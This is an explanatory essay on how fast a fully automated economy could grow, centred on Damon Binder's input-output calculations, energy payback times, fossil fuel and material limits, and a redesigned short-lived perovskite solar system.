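Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even if AI did no research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar model. In it, growth under full automation is proportional to the growth of computing power and robots, but tasks that only people can do hold back a partly automated economy. Lemoine's results fit this pattern, since energy grows quickly in his automated energy sector while labour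 holds back the rest of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates growth from how fast robots earn back their purchase price, which leaves out any delay in building power plants for them.

*The Economics of Transformative AI* raises the possibility that energy could also become relatively more expensive as machines become cheap. That would happen if robots multiplied faster than the power supply. But in the growing case of the example, robots build the power supply too, and energy becomes about 3.7% cheaper each year relative to other goods.

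Ray and Mookherjee's model leaves out energy, which is a smaller mistake if machines can also build power plants. The model could then treat energy as one more product, and growth could continue as long as there were enough land and minerals. Growth would still be slower than in a model where energy is free, because part of the robots' output would have to go into power plants.

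## How fast a fully automated economy could grow with present methods

If robots can build both robots and power plants, the speed of growth depends on how long the machines take to reproduce themselves. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, and eventually in days or even hours. A reader objected that solar power rules this out, because a panel takes one to four years to produce the energy used to make it.

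Davidson and Hadshar base the first figure partly on what a robot could earn. A robot working day and night, twice as productively as the average person, would do work worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small yearly share of the factory's cost. If manufacturers now spread that cost over ten years and the number of robots doubles in one, each robot's share of it must be ten times as large. Building factories faster than usual also costs extra. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to a year or less.

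The later speed-up comes from experience curves, which describe how a product gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the doubling time falls tenfold each time robot production grows by one to five factors of ten. They also estimate that sunlight could power 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as anyone has built so far, so production could grow by nine factors of ten. The slow end of the range gives a doubling time of a few days, and the middle gives a few hours. The fast end gives less than a second, so the extrapolation clearly fails at some point. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold growth back.

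Power plants are one such kind of equipment. Even if all the energy from solar panels went into making more panels,

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time.

Because growth compounds, the energy supply can double in 0.69 times the payback time. That is about eight months for a payback time of one year, and a little under three years for a payback time of four years. With a one-year payback time, doubling can take less than a year because the first new panels start producing energy before the year is over. Doubling in four days would require a payback time of less than six days.

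Another reader replied that no physical law sets the payback time at a year. Duckweed, a small water plant that also lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two. This is a good argument about future technology, but it doesn't apply to an economy that has to use the panels factories make now.

### From input-output tables to a growth rate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the growth limit for a whole economy in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts from US input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and adds the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out. In the first part, he assumes that robots and computers do all the work but that production methods stay the same.

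An invented economy with only two industries shows how the calculation works. A factory with 50 machines makes 100 new machines a year, using 200 units of electricity. A power station with 100 machines supplies the 200 units, and nothing wears out. The economy's 150 machines therefore produce 100 more each year, so it can grow at a rate of 100/150, or 0.67 a year.

Each industry also has a payback time. The factory needs six months to make as many machines as it contains. The power station's 100 machines took 200 units of electricity to make, which the station generates in one year. Even if all its electricity went into making machines for new power stations, the electricity supply couldn't grow faster than 1.0 a year. In steady growth every industry expands at the same rate, so the whole economy can't grow faster than that either. The actual rate is lower because the factory has to expand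 too. In this simple case the two payback times add up to 1.5 years, and 1/1.5 again gives a growth rate of 0.67 a year.

If the power station needed 400 machines instead of 100, its payback time would be four years and the economy could grow at only 0.22 a year, just below the cap of 0.25. If electricity took nothing to produce, the rate would be 2.0. A slow industry can limit the whole economy's growth, but speeding it up helps only until the other industries become the main constraint.

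Binder's calculation has one equation for each product:

output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × stock of equipment.

The maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which a single set of outputs satisfies all the equations. The solution also gives the size of each industry. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%, and primary metals such as steel from 0.6% to 6.7%. Making robots and running data centres together account for only about 2% of output.

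### The rate with robots, delays and consumption

The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds more of the costs of a real economy. "Round the clock" means plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.59 means output grows by 80% in a year.

| Included in the calculation (each row adds to the one above) | Rate per year, present hours | Doubling time | Rate per year, round the clock | Doubling time |
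|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much equipment in mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 36 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

If plants never stopped, the fourth row would be 0.95, which corresponds to a doubling time of about nine months. Binder expects robots to need some downtime, but less than human crews do, so he estimates a doubling time of nine to 14 months before accounting for consumption.

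Replacing workers costs little in this calculation because Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four people and that one computer server replaces about 130. The second assumption is very uncertain, since estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000. In Binder's detailed results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. This effect is larger than he suggests in his summary of the series, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), where he writes that such an increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly".

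At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy grows by about a third in six months, so a building that stands unfinished for that long in effect costs a third more. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six for buildings. Six months corresponds to about a year of construction, since many of the materials arrive only towards the end. Building in a year is ambitious but plausible, because most factories now take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

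The last row depends on what people want, not on what machines can do. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − ρ) / θ.

Here ρ is again the discount rate, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. His results fit a ρ of 10% a year and a θ of 1.5. For the round-the-clock economy, these values give a growth rate of (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or about 0.33, which matches his 0.32 apart from rounding. To grow this fast, society would have to reinvest a little over half of its net output.

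In 2018 only about a tenth of the world's net output went into expansion. If that share stayed the same, a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year would mean growth of about 6% a year and a doubling time of nearly 12 years. Binder argues that people invest so little today because additional factories would have no workers, and that they would invest far more if robots could staff them. This is plausible, since the return on investment would be many times higher than now. But even with full automation, growth could stay fairly slow because people preferred to consume, which weakens his claim that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen.

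One reader asked who would want a new car every other day. Others replied that countries could put unlimited output into an arms race. Binder also relies on competition between countries. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested only half its output, the other would produce twice as much after two years. Ordinary demand would also last for a while, since by his estimate giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At a doubling time of 26 months, a tenfold increase would take about seven years.

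A rate of 0.32 means that output grows by 38% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year, and gives about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will occur this century. Binder's calculation doesn't test those odds. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

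### Other countries and computer chips

Binder tested whether his result is peculiar to the United States by repeating the free-labour calculation for 17 other rich countries, using less detailed tables. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of 21 and 12 months. The United States rate by this method is 0.54, which is also the average. Binder found no reliable figures for China, a serious gap because so much of the world's heavy industry is there. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher, since Chinese factories use more labour and less equipment.

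Chips raise a more serious objection. One reader suspected that the most advanced chip factories would be the hardest part of the economy to double every year. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. He was describing an economy that has already adapted to fast growth, and he admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that averages for a broader industry could hide a shortage. His reply is therefore convincing for the long run but not for the first few years, when the world would have to expand a small number of extremely complex factories. He also concedes that if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, growth could be much slower until the cost of computing fell.

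### Why this is faster than 24% a year

In the two-sector model of the world economy, growth could reach at most 24% a year, also with free labour and no consumption. If growth compounds continuously, as in Binder's figures, the economy would double in 2.9 years. Binder's corresponding rate at present working hours is 61% a year, which gives a doubling time of 14 months.

Much of the difference comes from what the economy makes. Dupont and colleagues' model has one all-purpose good, so expanding turbine production requires the same mix of equipment and buildings as expanding hotels, hospitals or anything else. In Binder's economy, industries that contribute nothing to growth don't expand, and the output goes into machinery, metals and construction instead. A model with more industries can concentrate output more closely in those that reproduce quickly. For the United States, Binder gets 0.54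 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398.

Some of the gap may also come from the data, since one model covers the world in 2018 and the other the United States in 2017. Running plants round the clock widens the gap. The same machines then make more goods each year, which raises Binder's free-labour rate from 0.61 to 0.85.

In the second part of the series, Binder calculates how fast today's US economy could shift to heavy industry while people keep at least their present consumption. Machinery and metals production can double within months because both industries are small today. Energy takes longest, since it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. If society reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to start work, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the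 first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings almost no further gain, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra investment. Existing buildings help little, because most are in use and many of the others, such as spare housing, make poor factories.

The third part allows production methods to change, but only to ones that people use now or have used in the past. Robots don't need offices, canteens or personnel departments. Leaving these out raises the round-the-clock growth rate, with delays included, from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which doubles the economy in nine or ten months. (The 0.68 differs from the earlier 0.59 because it leaves out depletion and treats delays industry by industry.) The rate rises to about 1.3 if there is also good management at every plant, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and more robots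 in place of specialised machinery.

Old production methods could raise the growth rate further. The free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines that take time to reproduce. With cheap robots, a mill with many workers and little equipment could again be the better choice. Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the offices and least about how far manufacturers could cut the cost of their equipment. The range excludes consumption, and he didn't recalculate depletion for the new mix of methods.

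### How long fossil fuels would last

An economy that doubles every year or two would soon use up the best deposits of coal, oil and gas, so Binder estimates how much fuel it would take to build a second capital stock as large as today's, and then several more. For oil, he assumes that about a third of all the oil ever used went into today's capital. The last three columns of the table show how much more equipment it would take to extract a unit of fuel if the economy were 2, 5 or 10 times its present size.

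| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Used to build today's capital | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 500 | 2 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 38 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | Over 9,600 | 130 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Doubling the capital stock would take 500 billion barrels of oil for the new capital itself, and 700 to 1,000 billion including transport, chemicals and other uses during the expansion. That would leave 500 to 800 billion barrels. The second doubling would need about twice as much oil as the first, so the oil would run out before it was complete.

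The estimate of 500 billion barrels is probably too high because, as one reader pointed out, some of the equipment made with this oil has since worn out. The world's capital stock equals about 14 years of investment at the 2018 rate. At today's 100 million barrels a day, a third of the oil used in 14 years is about 170 billion barrels. By that estimate, the remaining oil could support two doublings instead of one, though at the growth rates in question the second would extend growth by only a year or two. The reader added that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes.

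Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, or about three doublings. Binder sees no geological limit for coal at any plausible size of economy. But if building a capital stock the size of today's takes 130 billion tonnes of coal, 9,600 billion tonnes are enough for only about six doublings, even if nobody burns coal for anything else. At 14 months per doubling, that would take seven years.

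Growth would also slow before the fuel ran out, as oil and gas became harder to extract. If producing them took five times as much equipment, the round-the-clock growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, and with 20 times as much, to 0.23, a doubling time of three years. Poorer metal ores would slow growth far less. Copper is in the tightest supply of the common metals, and an economy five times as large would need about twice as much equipment per tonne to mine it. Binder estimates that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by about 0.02, partly because steel, the metal the economy needs most, comes from abundant iron ore.

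Emissions are a stronger reason than scarcity to stop burning fossil fuels. Burning 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil would release roughly 300 to 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as the world now emits from all fossil fuels in a decade. Binder says burning coal on such a scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

### How much energy slows growth

In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. He compares an economy using today's energy mix with one that runs on electricity from current solar panels. The doubling times are the shortest that each payback time allows.

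| Industry | Payback time, present mix | Shortest doubling time | Payback time, all solar | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 28 days | 4 days | 3 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 21 days | 1.6 years | 13 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 20 days | 29 days | 20 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 13 days | 19 days | 13 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 13 days | 19 days | 13 days |
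| Computing | 10 days | 7 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| **Whole economy** | – | **7 months** | – | **17 months** |

The growth rates behind the last row are 1.15 a year with the present mix and 0.48 with solar power. They are not comparable with the 0.59 in the first part because they leave out delays, depletion, consumption, and things that only people need, such as offices.

Energy has the longest payback time with either fossil fuels or solar power, but with fossil fuels it is only slightly longer than that of machine tools. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would be about 1.5 per year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to between five and six. Today's energy supply would therefore slow a fully automated economy only moderately. Solar power would slow it much more, since the power industry alone would need at least 13 months to double.

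The first part of the series gives its own estimates for electricity, using equipment costs projected for 2030. These estimates include offices but still leave out delays and consumption.

| Power supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

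Solar without storage allows considerably faster growth here than in the fourth part, even though the rest of the economy there is leaner and should grow faster. The fourth part must therefore assume that solar power needs more equipment. So estimates of how much a switch to solar would slow growth vary widely.

A reader objected that four hours of battery storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The first four hours lengthen the doubling time by about six months. If each additional four hours did the same, 12 hours of storage would bring the doubling time to around two and a half years. The increase would be smaller if some factories ran only while the sun was shining, or if nuclear power provided part of the supply, though the table doesn't include the years it takes to build reactors.

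In his summary, Binder estimates that an electrified economy at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one, before subtracting consumption. With solar power and batteries, it would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year. Delays would lower that rate to about 0.4, and saving according to his formula would lower it to 0.2. At 0.2, the economy would double every three and a half years, compared with every 30 years at the world's 2018 growth rate.

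The solar objection is therefore right that present panels can't support doubling in days or weeks. But cheaper energy alone would not be enough to reach Davidson and Hadshar's fastest estimates. With present machinery, an economy with free energy would still need more than five months to double, and the machine tool industry on its own would need 20 days.

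## How fast growth could be with a power system redesigned for quick payback

Solar power would slow the growth of a fully automated economy because today's panels take a year or more to produce the energy used to make them. But manufacturers build panels to survive outdoors for 25 years or more, and most of the material in them serves that purpose. In a power system that doubled every few months, few panels would be old at any given time, so this durability would be wasted. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore designs a solar power system that lasts only a year. He finds that it could produce as much energy in about 10 days as it takes to build.

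### A power system that lasts a year

Fossil fuels and nuclear power could in principle pay back about as quickly as solar. Binder chooses solar because fossil fuels are finite and emit carbon dioxide, and because reactors are large and slow to build.

His panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick captures nearly all the light it can use. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel.

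A square metre of the film, with its share of cables and power converters, takes 6 megajoules to make. In the IEA PVPS example, a square metre of an ordinary solar plant takes 3,130 megajoules, including operation and dismantling. At a sunny site, the film would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so it would return the 6 megajoules in less than two days.

Supplying power at night and to distant users takes more equipment. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron as they charge and turn it back into rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but the ore costs almost nothing. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90% but need about ten times as much material for the same storage. The table shows the energy needed to build a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

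| Part of the system | Energy to build it, megajoules per watt delivered | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

The distance between the panels and their users affects the payback time more than any property of the panels does. The payback time would be 4.3 days if users lived next to the panels and 28 days if they lived 3,000 kilometres away. Using panels half as efficient as Binder assumes would raise the payback time only from 10.4 days to about 12.

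These figures use the energy manufacturers now need to make a kilogram of each material. At the thermodynamic minimum, the least energy that the chemistry allows, the payback time would be 3.4 days. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice that minimum. The design's advantage over ordinary panels therefore comes mostly from using less material, rather than from making materials more efficiently.

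### From payback time to a growth limit

If the power system used all its output to build more of itself, it could grow at a rate of 1/10.4 a day, or just under 10% a day. That is a rate of 35 a year, and the system would double in about a week. This leaves out the factories that make the film, metal and batteries, which also take energy to build and whose number has to grow as fast as the power system does.

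Making aluminium for the power lines, for example, adds 2.97 days to the payback time. A smelting pot designed to last a year takes 2.6 terajoules to build (a terajoule is a million megajoules). Making that year's aluminium takes about 62 terajoules, so after 16 days, making aluminium has taken as much energy as building the pot.

If aluminium production grows at a rate g per day, the stock of pots has to grow at the same rate. For every unit of energy that goes into aluminium, another 16 × g units must go into new pots. At 5% a day that is 0.8 units, which raises aluminium's contribution to the payback time from 2.97 days to about 5.3 days.

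Binder makes the same estimate for 36 processes. He multiplies each one's contribution to the payback time by the number of days its equipment needs to break even, and the products add up to 154. The full payback time in days is therefore

payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g.

Since the growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the limit is the solution of

154g² + 10.4g = 1.

This gives a g of 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, and a doubling time of 13 days. The payback time at that rate is 18.7 days, of which new factories account for 8.3 days. At the world's 2018 growth rate, they would account for about a quarter of an hour. Equipment adds more to the payback time when growth is fast, for the same reason that it slowed growth more than running energy did in the two-sector model.

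Delays lower the limit further. A wait of L days multiplies the effective energy requirement by e^(gL), where g is the daily growth rate. In Binder's design the average wait is 2.4 days, partly because a panel installed in the evening produces nothing until sunrise. Most factories take two to three weeks to build, and those that run hottest, such as aluminium smelters, take up to five weeks. At the resulting growth rate, spending energy evenly over three weeks of construction raises a factory's effective energy requirement by about 64%.

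| Included in the calculation (each row adds to the one above) | Growth limit per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of the power system | 35 | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories | 20 | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build factories | 16 | 16 days |

All three rows assume that the factories are next to one another. In practice, materials would spend time on trains and in warehouses between factories, and most of the system's energy would pass through two or three of these links. Even with the longest delay Binder tests, 12 days per link or 24 to 36 days in total, the doubling time stays at about a month or less. He expects an economy run by AI to cut most of these delays to less than a day.

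A system with no storage or long power lines would pay back its energy in 1.7 days, six times as fast, but its doubling time would fall only from 16 days to 9. With such a short payback time, the factories and delays are what mostly limit growth. So doubling in hours, the fastest of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates, looks out of reach for any power system of this kind. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Binder does not rule out doubling in several days if molecular-scale machines could do all their work on site, without power lines.

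### Similar energy returns, very different growth

Over its lifetime, the one-year system returns about 35 times the energy used to build it (365/10.4), while a panel that lasts 25 years and pays back in one year returns 25 times. If neither system had to grow, the difference would hardly matter, because replacing worn-out equipment would take about 3% of output for the one-year system and 4% for the panels.

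For growth the difference is enormous. Payback time alone limits the one-year system to a rate of 35 a year and the 25-year panel to a rate of 1. In general,

growth limit from payback time = energy return / lifetime.

The new system has 1.4 times the return and a twenty-fifth of the lifetime, so its growth limit is 35 times as high.

The two returns are close partly because they cover different equipment. The 10.4-day payback includes storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, but the one-year payback for an ordinary panel does not. Without the storage and lines, the new system's return would be about 210. The one-year payback is also shorter than the 3.6 years in the IEA PVPS example. Adjusting for either difference would widen the gap in returns. The gap in growth limits would widen in proportion and remain larger than the gap in returns by the ratio of the two lifetimes.

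### Whether the parts would last a year

All-perovskite panels are still far from mass production. In *The resource demands of multi-terawatt-scale perovskite tandem photovoltaics*, Wagner, Suo and colleagues (2024) put them at level 3 on the nine-level scale engineers use to rate a technology's readiness, and put panels that combine perovskite with silicon at level 7 or 8. Tandem PV, a company working on perovskite-silicon panels, has financed a 40-megawatt demonstration factory, according to Latitude Media's *The perovskite bet that could transform solar*. But keeping the silicon would defeat the purpose of Binder's design, because silicon cells take much more energy to make than perovskite cells.

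Durability is the main technical doubt. *A Simultaneous Synergistic Protection Mechanism in Hybrid Perovskite-Organic Multi-junctions* (2025) describes a test of solar cells over 61 cycles of 12 hours of light and 12 hours of darkness. Cells with only perovskite lost 33% of their performance, while those with an organic layer on top lost very little, so a second layer can protect the first. But Binder's panel has perovskite in both layers and would have to survive 365 such cycles outdoors.

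Poor durability matters less when growth is fast. If the whole power system lost a third of its output every two months, the doubling time in the growth equation would rise only from 13 days to 14, because most of the equipment would be a few weeks old at any moment. In an economy that doubled every five or six months, building and replacing the power system would take about 12% of its output, compared with 6% if the equipment worked perfectly for a year.

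Heavier protection would slow growth more. *Divergent Solid-state Conversion Pathways in Evaporated All-perovskite Tandem Solar Cells* (2026) reports tests of all-perovskite cells in a dark oven at 65°C, but those cells had a glass cover. A sheet of glass one millimetre thick weighs 2.5 kilograms per square metre. Making it would take nine times as much energy as making the film, assuming 15 megajoules per kilogram, the figure Binder uses for the film's silica coating. The payback time would rise from 10 days to 27, and the doubling time from 13 days to at least 22. That would still be very fast, but the shorter times depend on plastic and thin coatings being enough to keep moisture out.

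The batteries have a similar weakness. Researchers have shown that the catalyst Binder chose works for hundreds of hours, but a year has 8,760 hours. The risk here is small, because simpler catalysts would only lower the share of energy the batteries return from about 55% to 50%.

### Scarce materials

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). The table compares known reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, with the materials Binder's system would need at that size and at larger sizes.

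| Millions of tonnes | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | At most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Caesium reserves would be enough for about 60 terawatts and iodine reserves for about 70. A system that started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would reach both limits in about a month.

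The rate of iodine mining would become a problem sooner than the size of reserves. Schnebele (2026), in *Iodine*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, puts 2025 world output, excluding the United States, at 34,000 tonnes. At that rate, producing the 1.6 million tonnes needed for an 18-terawatt system would take 47 years. Wagner and colleagues calculate that panels with a peak output of one terawatt would use 36.5% of a year's iodine production. Delivering 18 terawatts around the clock would take panels with a peak output of about 150 terawatts, and therefore about 55 years of production.

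Wagner and colleagues see no substitute for iodine in these cells. The oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes of it, but each tonne is dissolved in 17 million tonnes of seawater. Pumping that much water up 10 metres would add less than two days to the payback time, so the pumping energy alone would not rule out seawater as a source. Separating the iodine would take more energy, and the number of pumping stations would have to grow as fast as the rest of the system. Caesium is easier to avoid, since Binder thinks perovskite layers without it should be possible.

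Panels that last only a year also make recycling essential. Without it, even an 18-terawatt system that had stopped growing would use up today's iodine reserves in four years. *Periodic Module Rejuvenation Provides Early Market Entry* proposes recycling all-perovskite panels at regular intervals, because these panels do not yet last for decades. Binder's system would have to do this on a vast scale.

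Binder's figures suggest that copper would run short before panels covered most of the Earth's land, although he writes that it would happen only afterward. Copper reserves would run out at about 1,100 terawatts and all known resources at about 1,700, while covering all land would provide 6,000. The difference in timing is only weeks, because the system would double every 16 days. At that rate it would grow from 18 terawatts to 6,000 in about four and a half months, so growth at the maximum rate could only be brief.

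### How far to trust the estimates

Binder developed the design with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic. A later version, Claude Opus 4.8, sized the lightest factory that could do each job and estimated how long it would take to build. Nobody has built such factories, so these estimates are less certain than the figures for energy needed per kilogram of material, which come from measurements of real industries.

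Binder checks the factory design by comparing its ten most important processes with similar industries today. In most cases, today's equipment takes one to six times as long to break even as the new design, though for two processes it breaks even sooner. Trucking takes 19 times as long, mainly because Binder's vehicles would run around the clock.

In a stronger test, Binder replaces the imagined factories with today's by entering the system's list of materials into the US input-output tables. The factories and all their suppliers then need as much equipment as they do now. The growth limit falls from 20 to 7.8 a year, and the doubling time rises from 13 days to 32, before counting any delays. This result doesn't depend on the AI's factory designs, so a month is a safer estimate than two weeks.

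The list of materials could still be too short. If every part of the system and its factories needed ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, the equation would become 1,540g² + 104g = 1, and the power industry's doubling time would be 81 days, compared with at least 13 months for an industry that uses today's solar panels. The design could therefore be badly wrong in its details without changing the conclusion that a much shorter payback time is possible.

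### What would hold growth back instead

The redesigned power system could double every 16 days, but an economy that kept present methods in all other industries would take more than five months to double, even if energy were free. To grow as fast as the power system, the economy would have to redesign nearly everything else too.

Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up, but vehicles, robots and computer chips might not. These products have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing, and it is harder to calculate from physics how quickly factories could make them.

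Robot production now grows far more slowly, with output doubling about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, so an industry that doubled every 16 days would reach the limit in less than three months. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but output can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open.

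Advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Dutch company ASML can make about 65 of these machines a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. That estimate assumes there are no humanoid robots, so a fully automated economy could probably do better. But if the economy doubled every 16 days, a machine that took a year to arrive would come after nearly 23 doublings, when the economy was more than seven million times as large. Chip makers would have to cut the wait from months to days, find a simpler way to make chips, or rely on chips the economy already had.
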